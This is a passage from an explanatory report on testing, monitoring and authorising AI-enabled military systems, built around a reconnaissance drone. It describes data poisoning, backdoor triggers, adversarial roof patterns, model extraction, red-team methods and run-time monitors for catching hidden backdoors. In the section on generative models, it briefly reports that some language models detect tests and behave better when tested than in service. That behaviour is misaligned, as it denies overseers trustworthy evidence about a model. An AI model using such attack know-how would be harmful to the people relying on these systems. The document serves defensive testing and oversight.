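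CMMC would have been a weak basis for AI security even with Phase 2 in force, because it mainly protects the confidentiality of information, whereas poisoning and evasion attacks damage integrity. A contractor could pass every CMMC assessment and still deliver a model with a backdoor that came from a purchased dataset.

### What the fiscal 2027 bill would add

The next NDAA was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version, *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), to the full Senate in June. The House passed its own on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). On 8 December the Senate committee's leaders released what they described as negotiated text (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Both chambers released versions that day, and the headline of Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top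 Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that they had not settled everything. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

The most relevant proposals are in a House subcommittee's May 2026 draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1501 would create a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities that arise in development, testing, procurement, fielding or operation. For example, if an analyst found that a roof pattern was fooling the drone, other programmes that use a similar model might learn of it from the report.

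*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the draft provides for protected disclosures but is vague about other details. The programme's value would depend partly on which events count as incidents and who receives the reports.

Two other proposals in the May draft have the same section numbers as the 2026 law's AI security provisions, but different contents. The draft's section 1512 would create a framework for rapidly securing, authorising and deploying AI models on the DoD's shared AI platforms. The draft's section 1513 would require the DoD to update its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI that materially influences decisions about the use of force. The updated policies would have to require testing and "rapid revalidation".

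The second proposal could apply to the drone even though it carries no weapons, because commanders might use its reports to choose targets. "Revalidation" is the closest any of these American provisions comes to an explicit duty to retest. The proposal's summary does not specify an interval or the events that would require revalidation.

Another section of the May draft would have added at least three weapon platforms to a demonstration of near real-time monitoring and continued the work until September 2028. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has a section with the same title. It also contains a pilot programme on automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems.

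Negotiators renumbered and revised parts of the bill between May and December. Programmes should therefore check the enacted text before planning around the incident programme or the revalidation rule. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### From threats to security controls

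The laws name threats but leave the countermeasures to the DoD. As a starting point, Appendix B of the DoD's AI guide lists security controls, which are standard safeguards identified by codes. AU-6, for example, is the control for reviewing records of what users have done.

Appendix B divides a system's life into four phases: design and acquisition, development, deployment and use, and monitoring. For each phase, one table pairs threats with broad countermeasures, and another lists controls to consider and shows whether each applies to the infrastructure layer, the AI model or both.

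The appendix gives one list of controls for all the threats in a phase, without matching controls to individual threats. The development list has well over a hundred entries. Someone on the drone programme therefore has to work out which controls would stop a particular attack.

The guide's definition of model poisoning, for example, covers tampering with the training process as well as the data. The broad countermeasure is to secure the training environment and monitor training, so that developers know the model learned from the right data. The guide's main text connects several controls with backdoors and threats to training. The table applies these controls to the drone, along with SR-4, a design-phase control on the origin of components and data.

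| Control | How the drone's contractor might apply it | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Record where every batch of images came from | An honest supplier whose images an enemy had staged |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Require image suppliers to report any break-in | A break-in that the supplier has not noticed |
| SI-7, integrity checks | Confirm that approved images and model files have not changed | Images that were poisoned before approval |
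| SA-11(1), code analysis | Examine the training software for malicious changes | Poisoned data that passes through sound software |
| AU-6, audit review | Check who added or relabelled images | An authorised employee who makes plausible changes |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Raise an alert when data or training settings change unexpectedly | Small changes during a routine update |

These controls make poisoning harder, but none tests whether the finished model has a backdoor. The guide separately calls for testing in a realistic, contested environment to make sure countermeasures work.

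The lists are weaker for systems in service. The development list includes penetration testing (control CA-8), in which testers try to break into the system. The deployment and monitoring lists omit it, although they include continuous monitoring, vulnerability scanning and general assessments of controls. A programme that followed only these lists could plan penetration tests of the drone before fielding but none afterwards.

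Unlike the two laws, the guide lists evasion among the deployment threats. But it gives the same broad countermeasures for every threat in that phase, such as encryption, identity checks, scanning and monitoring. These would do little against a painted roof, so the drone programme would still need its own requirement for evasion.

### British and NATO rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, published in November 2024, covers the dependability of military AI throughout a system's life. It treats security together with safety, ethics and performance, whereas the American laws treat it separately. The directive puts into practice ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. Under the principle of reliability, AI-enabled systems must be robust and secure, and the ministry must regularly review and test the limits within which they perform acceptably.

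The principle gives particular weight to systems that learn over time or move to new surroundings. If British forces trained the drone's model on desert roads and then sent the drone to the Baltic, they would have reason to test it again even if the software had not changed. Similarly, the DoD's instruction on operational testing includes a new operating environment among its grounds for further tests. The British principle calls for "regular" testing but doesn't specify an interval.

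In 2023 Britain's defence ministry also began to replace its process for accrediting the security of military computer systems in general. Under the new approach, called Secure by Design, the people responsible for a system manage its security risks throughout its life. This resembles the American move towards continuous monitoring.

NATO's rules are more general. In their 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, the allies agreed to test the safety, security and robustness of AI for defined uses throughout its life cycle. They can use NATO's certification procedures or their own. The strategy's principles set no common pass mark or retest interval, and each member remains responsible for approving its own weapons. If two allies bought the same drone, they could test it against different attacks and at different times. Each would need to see the other's test conditions before relying on its results.

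### From a legal duty to a requirement for the drone

Section 1513 requires the Secretary's framework to cover supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. No test could show that the drone's contractor had failed to meet this duty, because it tells the Secretary to address a risk and does not tell the contractor what to achieve. A testable version might be:

> Before each quarterly retraining, the contractor's checks must detect at least 90% of the image batches in which a government red team has altered 100 or more images or labels. The checks must reject no more than 2% of unaltered batches. The contractor must report each detection to the programme office within 24 hours.

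The requirement is set as a number of altered images rather than a percentage, in line with the findings of Souly and colleagues. The figure of 100 is a starting point. Testers should try to poison a copy of the drone's model with fewer images and lower the figure if they succeed. The limit on false alarms prevents the contractor from passing by rejecting almost everything.

To test the requirement, the red team could copy the next training set and alter 30 batches without telling the staff who check them. The team should use every route by which images enter the set, including purchased collections, recent flights and outside labelling firms. The altered copy must stay separate from the real set so that the test does not poison the next model.

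If the contractor's checks missed 10% of altered batches, they would catch all 30 only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so a perfect score would be good evidence that the checks meet the detection threshold. Seven or more misses would occur less than 3% of the time at that rate, and would be good reason to reject the claim. Three misses would be inconclusive, and the red team would need to test more batches. The team would also have to run enough unaltered batches to measure the false-alarm rate.

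Altering thirty batches every quarter might cost too much or delay the new model. The red team could instead alter ten each quarter and combine the results of three quarters, if the contractor has not changed its checks during that time. The contract should also state that a contractor that fails a trial may not deliver another model until it has repaired its checks and passed a new trial.

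## Testing before a system is fielded

The trial of the contractor's data checks would be one of a series of tests before the drone enters service. Two American manuals set most of the rules for these tests. The Department of War's manual of February 2026 governs cyber tests during development, and the Department of Defense's (DoD) manual of December 2024 governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems. Guidebooks offer further advice, among them the DoD's general guide to cyber developmental testing. Its third version came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre on cybersecurity.

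Testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, most with no obvious meaning. Small changes in an image can alter the model's output, and developers often change the system faster than testers can study it. These problems make it risky to generalise from one test. Testers have to choose a sample of conditions and attacks, and be able to explain why the results should hold for those they did not test.

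### Assessing the risk to the mission

The programme's cyber working group carries out a mission-based cyber risk assessment, which identifies and ranks the ways a cyber attack could stop the system from doing its job. The group draws on the system's design, its known weaknesses, any earlier test results and intelligence about the enemy. It must also hold a wargame in which operators, design engineers and people playing attackers and defenders work through an attack. The assessment produces detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of possible weaknesses and recommendations for testing.

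For the drone, the group might compare jamming the radio link with painting truck roofs. Jamming stops every report, but the crew notices at once and can send another drone. If a painted roof hides even one truck, the analyst doesn't know that a report is missing and may tell a commander that the road is clear, so the group might rank the painted roof higher. An AI component adds many such unnoticed failures, which a group without a machine-learning specialist could easily overlook. The Department of War's manual calls for AI experts in the working group where appropriate.

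It is hard to foresee everything that could go wrong with a new kind of system. In a case study of language models that look up documents before they answer, SERC (2025), a university research centre for systems engineering, found that even experts struggled to write a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch. It therefore built a general model of how such systems work, with a reusable set of hazard scenarios that testers adapt to the particular system. A programme that added a language model to the drone's ground station could start from a similar set.

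Testers must also decide how closely to follow the ranking. The Department of War's manual says the assessment should inform later tests without limiting them. A sensible plan would reserve some of the red team's time for attacks nobody thought of in the wargame.

### Reviewing the attack surface

The risk assessment depends on knowing where an attacker could get in. The working group therefore maps the attack surface before the first assessment and revises the map as the assessment and later tests reveal more.

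The AI entry in the Department of War's table of things to consider lists the poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics, model extraction and "other attacks". It does not name evasion, so the drone's testers would need to add the camera's view themselves.

Other entries in the table also affect the AI component. The training images arrive through the supply chain, the contractor's retraining tools are part of a software production line, and the radio link can be attacked through the electromagnetic spectrum. The manual recommends evaluating a development environment, if possible, before anyone generates code in it. For the drone, this would mean inspecting the retraining computers before the contractor trains the first model, because a clean inspection afterwards would not prove that they were uncompromised during training.

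Deciding how far up the supply chain to test is harder. Testers cannot investigate everyone who contributed an image. The manual advises concentrating on the parts and suppliers that could do the most harm to the mission and give an enemy easy access. The public model the contractor builds on could do great harm because everything else depends on it. A small labelling firm might be easier to infiltrate. Both are probably higher priorities for testing than the drone's battery maker.

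The contract determines how much of this the testers can examine. The DoD's manual on AI tells them to help the programme manager obtain access to the training data, the model's parameters and the contractor's training methods. If the contract does not provide this access, the testers may be able to attack the model only from outside.

### Testing the model alone

Before putting the model on an aircraft, testers can use a laboratory computer to run it on thousands of images in a few minutes. The Department of Defense distinguishes four sets of data for this work.

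| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure the finished model in a way that developers and testers can both repeat | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge how the model handles examples it has never met | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the others. It must represent real operations, including familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and account for faulty inputs. For the drone, government staff might film roads that are not in the contractor's collection, in seasons and weather the contractor has rarely photographed.

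Testers have to choose how unfamiliar these images should be. If the images closely resemble the training images, a high score is little evidence of how the drone would do in a new country. But the drone may score low on images that are too strange because they show conditions in which nobody would fly it. The manual suggests measuring how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the place where the system will operate.

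The basic measurements are precision and recall. Suppose the independent set contains 500 vehicles, and the model reports 480, of which 450 are real. Its recall is 90%, because it found 450 of the 500. Its precision is about 94%, because 450 of its 480 reports were correct. Testers need both figures before they attack the model, because an attack could make it miss vehicles or send the analyst many false reports.

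Random variation in training makes the comparison harder to interpret. If the contractor trained the model five times on the same images, recall might range from 88% to 92%, so a two-point fall after a security fix would be weak evidence that the fix caused it. Testers can examine only the version the contractor delivers, which is cheaper, or ask for several training runs to learn how much the results vary. For the drone, the extra runs would probably be worth the cost once, before the first quarterly update.

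Testers also need to limit the number of tests they run under attack. If they vary the light in three ways, the height in four, the road surface in three, the vehicle in five and the roof pattern in ten, there are 1,800 combinations. Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual names, covers the interactions between conditions systematically. Fifty well-chosen images can include every pair of conditions at least once, such as each pattern on each type of vehicle. They could miss a weakness that appears only when three conditions coincide, so the testers might run all 1,800 combinations in simulation and use the fifty for flights.

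Fuzz testing, in which software generates random and unexpected inputs, can reveal crashes and odd behaviour. In differential testing, testers give the same input to similar systems and investigate differences in their outputs, such as a new model missing a truck that the previous version found. The AI guidebook also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to establish some properties without testing every case.

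### Testing the model inside the system

A model that does well in the laboratory may do worse on the drone. Contractors often compress a model to fit a small computer, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. The Department of Defense requires testers to consider the effects of compression or conversion. Testers should therefore repeat at least some of the attack tests on the drone's own computer, using the drone's camera and image-processing software.

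Weaknesses in the surrounding equipment can also help an attacker. The Department of War's manual calls for tests that exploit several weaknesses at once. For example, an enemy might jam the drone's radio link enough to degrade the pictures at the ground station, so that the analyst can't spot a painted truck that the model has missed. Testers who examined the jamming and the paint separately might judge each risk acceptable and miss the danger of the combination.

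Testers can use a real drone, a simulation or both. Flights are realistic but expensive, and they depend on the weather. A simulation can repeat the same attack thousands of times but may render dust or shadows inaccurately. A sensible compromise is to test widely in simulation, then use flights to check the most worrying results and a few of the reassuring ones.

Some attacks may damage the equipment, so the manual tells programme managers to pay for test articles that testers can destroy or restore. It also lets teams test on a closed-loop range without a provisional authorisation to test, an ATO or a certified DoD red team. The drone's testers could therefore try to corrupt its model on such a range before the paperwork for connecting it to a military network is ready.

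At this stage testers also examine resilience, the system's ability to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards. The Department of War requires measurable resilience requirements but lets the programme set the figures. Virginia Tech's FAIREST framework also covers resilience testing. For the drone, a simple test might start with a model that finds 90% of vehicles. The red team replaces it with a damaged version that finds 50%, and the testers record how long the crew takes to notice and restore the original. If 50 vehicles pass each hour, the system would miss about ten more vehicles than normal during a 30-minute recovery, and about two more during a six-minute one.

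This measure would reward a contractor for making the earlier model easy to reload, which might be cheaper than making the new one harder to attack. It would not help with an attack that nobody notices.

A drone that chose its own route would need further tests, because an attack on its model could change where it flew. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers such systems.

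### Attacking the system in an operational test

In an operational test, the drone's usual crew flies realistic missions while a red team tries to make the missions fail. The Department of Defense requires tests of AI-enabled systems to include data poisoning, interrogation (questioning a model to learn about it), evasion and extraction. It lists these attacks under live fire testing, which covers how well a system survives attack, including cyber attack. The department's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024) gives the detailed rules for live fire tests. The drone's programme manager should find out early whether the drone will go through live fire testing and, if it will not, write the four attacks into the operational test plan.

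Testers must decide whether to give the red team a copy of the model, which makes patterns easier to design. With full access, the red team finds weaknesses faster and the test comes closer to the worst case. Restricted access better shows what an ordinary opponent could manage. Cyber test plans must account for both the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, which suggests testing both ways.

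An attack that runs from the contractor's network to the drone's next update is harder to stage, because poisoning the real update would be reckless. The Department of War allows testers to split an attack into separate events if the results can be evaluated together. Testers can also use white cards, which are instructions to treat something as having happened. For example, the red team could break into a copy of the contractor's network, receive a white card to assume that its poisoned images got through, and then fly a drone whose model the testers had poisoned in a laboratory.

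Testing should cover the analyst as well as the model. If painted roofs hide 3% of trucks from the model, but the analyst notices a third of those on the video, only 2% go undetected. The analyst may notice fewer when watching four drones at once, or may trust the model enough to stop looking. The DoD's manual requires operational testers to assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Testers should give the analyst a normal workload and not reveal which trucks have painted roofs.

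Simulating the enemy realistically is also difficult. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's operational test office, calls for significant and sustained investment to modernise test infrastructure, partly so that testers can imitate enemy systems that use AI. The drone could do well against a red team with old tools simply because the team was a weak opponent.

### What 300 attacks can show

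The drone's requirement is that printed patterns cause the model to miss less than 1% of the trucks it would otherwise report. Testers need to know whether the model would have found the same truck with a plain roof, so they should fly each pass twice, once with the pattern and once without. A pair is usable only if the model finds the plain truck. If it finds 90% of plain trucks, testers will need about 333 pairs to get 300 usable ones.

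Even if none of the 300 trucks escapes, the true escape rate could be above zero. A pattern that fools the model once in 500 passes on average would produce no escapes in 300 passes more than half the time. Testers therefore calculate a 95% upper bound, which is the highest true rate that would produce a result this good at least 5% of the time. With no escapes, the bound *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 1%. Dividing three by the number of passes approximates this bound.

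If three trucks escape, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. If the true rate were 2.6%, three or fewer trucks would escape in 5% of tests. The result is therefore compatible with a drone that meets the requirement and with one that misses more than twice as many trucks as the requirement allows.

A test that allows no escapes is also hard for a good drone to pass. For each number of escapes allowed, the table shows how many passes testers need to support the 1% claim with 95% confidence, and how often a drone that meets the requirement would pass the test.

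| Escapes allowed | Passes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A drone twice as good as required would fail the shortest test nearly four times out of five. Longer tests are fairer but require more flights. The testers and the contractor should agree on one row of the table before the first flight. If the testers planned 299 passes, saw one escape and then continued to 473, a drone with a true escape rate of 1% would have nearly an 8% chance of passing the test, instead of 5%.

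Testers can easily break the assumption that the passes are independent. Suppose the red team prints only ten patterns and flies each one 30 times. If none works, the testers have good evidence about those ten patterns, but they have sampled only ten of all the patterns an enemy might print, so the upper bound on the share of patterns that work is about 26%. Using 300 different patterns once each would give much better evidence about patterns in general, although less about any one of them. Similarly, 300 passes on one sunny afternoon provide little evidence about winter conditions.

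Even testing 300 different patterns would not show how the model performs against an enemy who adapts. Suppose only one pattern in a collection of 1,000 fools the model, but it always works. If the testers draw a pattern at random for each pass, the average escape rate is 0.1%, and they have a 74% chance of seeing no escapes in 300 passes. An enemy who finds that pattern will paint it on every truck, and the escape rate will be 100%. The bound is correct for attacks chosen the way the testers chose theirs, but it does not apply to an opponent who keeps trying patterns and uses whatever works.

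A different kind of test can help with that opponent. The testers give specialists a copy of the model and a fixed amount of time to find any pattern that works reliably. If four specialists found nothing in 20 days, for example, a commander would have some idea of how much effort an enemy would need, though not a percentage. The drone's requirement should probably include both kinds of test.

### Reporting the results

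A cyber test report must describe the system as tested, including its versions and settings, and note any departure from the test plan. For each attack, it must give the methods used, the evidence of success and the effect on the mission. The Department of War also requires reports on what the defenders prevented, what they missed and how the system recovered.

A test report should include more detail when the system has an AI component. The drone's report should identify the exact model file, its training data and the version of the independent test set. It should state the confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle, because changing that threshold changes both recall and precision. It should also record what the red team knew about the model and how long it searched for an attack. Without these details, nobody could repeat the test on the next quarterly version or judge whether the old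 result still applied to it.

Testers must then decide how much to tell the contractor about successful attacks. To fix the problem, the contractor needs to see the pattern that fooled the model. But if the contractor adds that pattern to the training images, the model may simply learn to recognise it and remain vulnerable to similar ones. The testers could give the contractor half of the successful patterns and keep the rest for checking the repair, but the authorising official should receive all of them.

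Under the Department of War's manual, teams are to record the weaknesses in a deficiency database and recommend improvements. Work after the test seems to have received less attention in the past. The Navy's test force, OPTEVFOR, added a section on it in the fourth version of its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), five years after the first.

### Backdoors that testers cannot find

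A red team can test a system with emblems painted on roofs, but it cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares alone allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different emblems. A computer that tested a million of them every second would need tens of quadrillions of years to try them all, and a real trigger could be any shape or colour.

The Department of War suggests automated fuzzing to set off hidden backdoor triggers, with instruments on the system to detect the effects. This is worth doing, particularly for crude triggers, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the system has no backdoor. Testers can get more useful evidence by assuming that a backdoor has gone undetected and checking whether anyone would notice it in use.

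Testers would first train a copy of the drone's model with a backdoor of their own, such as one that makes the model ignore armoured vehicles with a certain emblem. The drone would also need a run-time monitor, which is separate software that checks the model's output while it runs. A simple monitor might detect moving objects and raise an alert whenever a vehicle-sized object crosses the picture and the model does not report it. The testers would then fly the drone with the altered model past vehicles with the emblem and count the alerts.

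If the monitor catches the failure in each of 59 independent trials, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of failures of that kind. They also need flights with the normal model to count false alarms, because a crew will soon switch off a monitor that raises too many. After testing, they must keep the altered model separate from the files that technicians load onto real drones.

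Testers should simulate both a backdoor that makes the model miss a vehicle and one that makes it report a tank as a truck, because the motion detector would catch only the first failure. They should also check how the contractor built the monitor. If it relies on a second model trained on the same images, the poisoned data may have affected both models.

### Generative models and agents

It is unclear whether the Department of Defense's operational test manual for AI still excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. No amendment removing the exclusion has been found. A programme manager can check for changes to the manual, and their dates, in the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*. The AI guidebook of February 2025 also left generative AI for a later edition.

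The exclusion does not exempt a language model from security testing. The Department of War's newer cyber manual covers all the department's systems, and its list of AI technologies includes natural language processing. If the drone's ground station used a language model to write daily summaries, testers would still have to attack it during development. Operational test results would be harder to judge, because two correct summaries of the same events may have almost no sentences in common.

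Some language models also generate statements that they may be undergoing a test, and they may behave better in tests than in service. A good test result from such a model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave in the field.

AI agents are even harder to test. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and offer options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined whether current methods allow such testing. It reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that they rely on eight assumptions that hold less well for agents.

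One assumption is that testers can describe the system's inputs in advance. The drone's model receives pictures from one camera, but an agent may choose which databases to search and which tools to use. Another assumption is that repeated trials measure the same thing. An agent works in steps, and the output of each becomes the input to the next. If each of 20 steps were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 82% of the time. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one wrong conclusion can cause errors in every later step. An agent that keeps a memory may also behave differently next week without any announced change.

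Combining agents creates further problems, because answers that are reasonable on their own may still conflict. Richard and colleagues conclude that a programme can complete all its required tests and still have a poor basis for predicting how the system will behave in the field. They locate the weakness in the argument that connects the test results to real operations.

The review covers published practices, so a military laboratory may have better methods it has not disclosed. It also did not assess how well people can supervise agents, which would require experiments with operators. But its conclusion fits the AI guidebook's warning about generalising from tests of much simpler models.

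Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, if the methods mature. A programme could limit an agent to a defined mission, judge the whole sequence of its actions as well as the final answer, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. It could also enforce rules while the agent works. If an agent plans the drone's flights, testing whether it chooses good routes would be very hard, but it would be much easier to test whether the flight computer rejects every route that enters closed airspace, whatever the agent requests. Testers could send thousands of forbidden routes straight to the flight computer without predicting what the agent would do.

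## Permission to operate and when it lapses

After the tests, the drone's authorising official has to decide whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable. The procedure is in Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 8510.01, reissued in 2022. The instruction applies to every DoD system with digital capabilities, including weapons and stand-alone computers.

### How a system gets its ATO

The procedure has seven steps: prepare, categorise, select, implement, assess, authorise and monitor. During preparation, the authorising official draws the system's boundary, which determines what the ATO covers. The drone's boundary might include the onboard computer, radio link and ground station but leave out the contractor's retraining computers. Those computers may need their own authorisation, because the Department of Defense's AI guide also applies the instruction to environments where developers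 build models for the department.

The programme then rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause, chooses security controls to match and puts them in place. An assessor checks whether the controls work as intended. The assessor's report must include results from developmental and operational tests, so the roof-pattern trial becomes part of the evidence.

The authorising official receives the security plan, the assessor's report and a plan for dealing with known weaknesses. Only government staff can hold this post, and they may delegate other tasks but not the authorisation decision. The instruction favours senior people from the organisation that needs the system, not just from its computing office, because they have to balance security against the mission. If the system's risk is "High" or "Very High", the chief information officer of the military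 service or agency must record agreement or disagreement before the official issues an authorisation to operate (ATO).

The official can grant an ATO, grant one with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. The official can also downgrade or revoke an ATO at any time if the risk warrants it, for example if intelligence showed that an enemy had obtained a copy of the drone's model.

### Expiry dates and annual reviews

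The 2014 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* required an authorisation to operate (ATO) to end within three years unless the system had a continuous monitoring programme that met DoD policy. The 2022 version states no maximum. It leaves detailed guidance to an online Knowledge Service, which only DoD staff and sponsored contractors can open, so the three-year limit may still appear there. The drone's programme manager should go by the date in the authorisation document.

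By the end of a three-year ATO, the drone might be running a model trained on different roads and vehicles than the one the official considered.

Programme managers must oversee reviews, tests and assessments of their systems at least once a year. Under the 2014 version, which described this in more detail, an assessor checked a subset of the controls each year and sent the official a signed report recommending either that the authorisation stay as it was or that it change to a denial. A denial meant shutting the system down and disconnecting it immediately.

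Under the 2022 instruction, each system's monitoring strategy largely determines what these assessments cover. An annual review of the drone might confirm that the ground station has its latest security patches and that former employees can no longer log in. The instruction does not require anyone to attack the recognition model. A programme that wants an annual attack should write it into the monitoring strategy before the official issues the first ATO, when the official has the most influence over the programme's plans.

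### An ATO with conditions

Sometimes a commander needs a system that still has a serious weakness. Suppose the drone's ground station cannot yet verify the digital signature on a model file, so anyone with a few minutes' access could load a tampered model. The official might let the drone fly on the condition that two technicians check every file by hand until the contractor delivers a fix.

The 2014 version reserved this kind of permission for systems with high or very high risks that nobody could fix immediately but that the mission justified accepting. The service's chief information officer had to approve it, the authorising official was supposed to review it within six months, and the chief information officer had to approve it again if the risk remained after a year. The 2022 version keeps the category but leaves its definition to the Knowledge Service.

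The AI guide also calls for a conditional ATO when a programme has skipped steps or lacks enough evidence for a normal decision. The programme must record the deficiencies and operate under a limited authorisation. This might apply to the drone if the contractor could not document where its training images came from.

A condition can also restrict how people use the system. If testers found that printed patterns hid 2% of trucks, twice the limit, the official could permit flights but require an analyst to watch the full video before anyone reports a road as clear. This would reduce the harm from the weakness without waiting for a better model.

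### The rule for AI models

The instruction doesn't require an ATO for technology below the level of a whole system, but it does require a smaller procedure called Assess Only. The AI guide puts trained models in this category, so only the infrastructure layer needs an ATO.

The evidence for a model should include where the DoD acquired it, how the developers trained it, the results of scans and cybersecurity tests, and records of changes. It should also include a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software's components. According to the guide, no single standard of sufficient evidence fits every case. Developers are supposed to work out with the authorising official exactly what each check must establish before a model moves to the next stage.

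Adding a model to an authorised system typically does not require a new authorisation to operate (ATO). Cybersecurity staff must still make sure that the model does not introduce unacceptable risk, and the system should get a new authorisation if its risk has changed. The authorising official makes the final decision on whether the risk has changed.

The rule is a reasonable compromise for software that changes often. If every quarterly model needed full reauthorisation, the paperwork could take longer than the three months the model is in service. But the rule depends heavily on how well the official can judge whether the risk has changed, and the evidence may not show that it has.

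Two checks accompany the rule. Staff should scan for known vulnerabilities and insecure code whenever they add a model. If a scan during testing finds a high or critical flaw, they retest after the infrastructure is repaired.

The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but DoD organisations should use it when they upgrade those systems, where feasible, and in their annual reviews. If the drone had entered service in June 2025, a month before the guide appeared, its owners could have kept flying it without assembling the new evidence straight away.

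The guide leaves the DoD's Chief Digital and AI Officer and the owners of each system to decide how often to check a model's performance and what level is too low. It calls for programmes to define the conditions for retraining before the system enters service. In some cases, an authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system, as long as someone documents the reasons and obtains an exception to policy.

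### What the rule could miss in a quarterly update

Suppose the contractor delivers the drone's April model on time. The technicians scan it, find no known flaws and add the results to the file. Because the model comes from the same contractor and has the same inputs, outputs and purpose as before, the official concludes that the risk has not changed, but that could be wrong in several ways.

The new training images might contain a backdoor, which the scan would miss. The model's training record could help, but only if it traces individual batches of images and someone checks them. A careless reader might accept a one-line statement that the contractor used "recent operational imagery", but it would reveal very little.

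Retraining, even on clean images, could make the model vulnerable to a roof pattern that the previous version resisted. The guide calls for cybersecurity test results but doesn't specify which attacks to repeat on a new version. If the contractor resubmitted January's roof-pattern results with April's model, the file might look complete even though the new model hadn't been tested against that pattern.

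Gradual decline is harder to spot. Imagine that patterns hide 0.5% of trucks from the model in the original file, and that each update raises this rate by a tenth. The eighth update would take it past the 1% limit, and the twelfth would bring it to about 1.6%. Reliably detecting the first increase, from 0.5% to 0.55%, would take more than 300,000 passes with each version, so comparing each model only with its predecessor would not work. The programme should test every version against the fixed limit.

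Some changes would not trigger the rule because they don't add a model. If analysts complained about false alarms, a technician might raise the model's confidence threshold for reporting a vehicle. The model file would stay the same, but the drone would miss more trucks, and a weaker pattern might be enough to hide one. A routine camera update could have a similar effect. The guide calls for a retest after administrators repair a flaw, but that would not cover an update that adds a feature.

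Moving the drone could also cause problems. DoD organisations are supposed to reuse one another's authorisation evidence to avoid duplicate work, a practice known as reciprocity, but the guide tells the receiving organisation to check that the evidence suits its own use. A unit that relied on tests from a different climate would have skipped that check, even if its ATO was in order.

The rule would work better against more conventional problems. A scan detects published flaws, the bill of materials should show a new software library, and the acquisition record should show a switch to a different public model. But these checks provide little evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

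The programme can close much of the gap by agreeing in advance with the official on what counts as a change in risk. For the drone, the list might include:

- a new base model or source of training images;
- a change to the confidence threshold, camera or image-processing software;
- use in a region or season that the tests did not cover;
- a failed roof-pattern test on the new version.

Any of these would require sending the file back to the official. A routine quarterly model that passed its attack tests could enter service without a new authorization to operate (ATO).

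### Autonomous weapons that change

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a more explicit retesting rule for weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone. It would apply if the DoD fitted the drone with a missile and let the recognition model select targets.

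Any change to such a weapon after its initial operational test requires further verification and testing. Testers repeat earlier tests, known as regression tests, to check whether the change has broken something that used to work. They must confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated, and they use automated tools where feasible.

They also look for new operating states. Examples of states are searching, tracking a target and returning to base, and an update could create a new one in which the drone keeps searching after it loses its radio link. New or altered states get additional tests as necessary, and the whole weapon may need another operational test. Weapons that required approval from senior officials may need it again if a modification substantially changes their algorithms, missions or targets.

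The Congressional Research Service's primer on US policy on lethal autonomous weapons gives machine learning as an example of something that can change a weapon's operating state and so require a retest. On that reading, every quarterly model for the armed drone would need one. The test would still be needed if retraining left the list of states unchanged, with the drone searching, tracking and returning as before, because the new model might start to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles. That would matter far more than an additional flight mode.

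A model that kept learning in flight would be hard to reconcile with the directive, because each mission could produce a slightly different weapon. The AI guide treats when a model stops learning as a decision about operational risk, and notes that it also affects the attack surface. Freezing the model between deliveries gives testers a definite version to examine.

The directive ties retests to changes in the weapon and sets no interval for them. Regression tests can show that a weapon that passed its safety tests in March still passes them in April, but they will not include an attack invented in between unless the testers add it. The directive expects the original tests to consider an enemy who adapts, so testers have good grounds for adding new attacks when they retest.

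### Continuous authorisation

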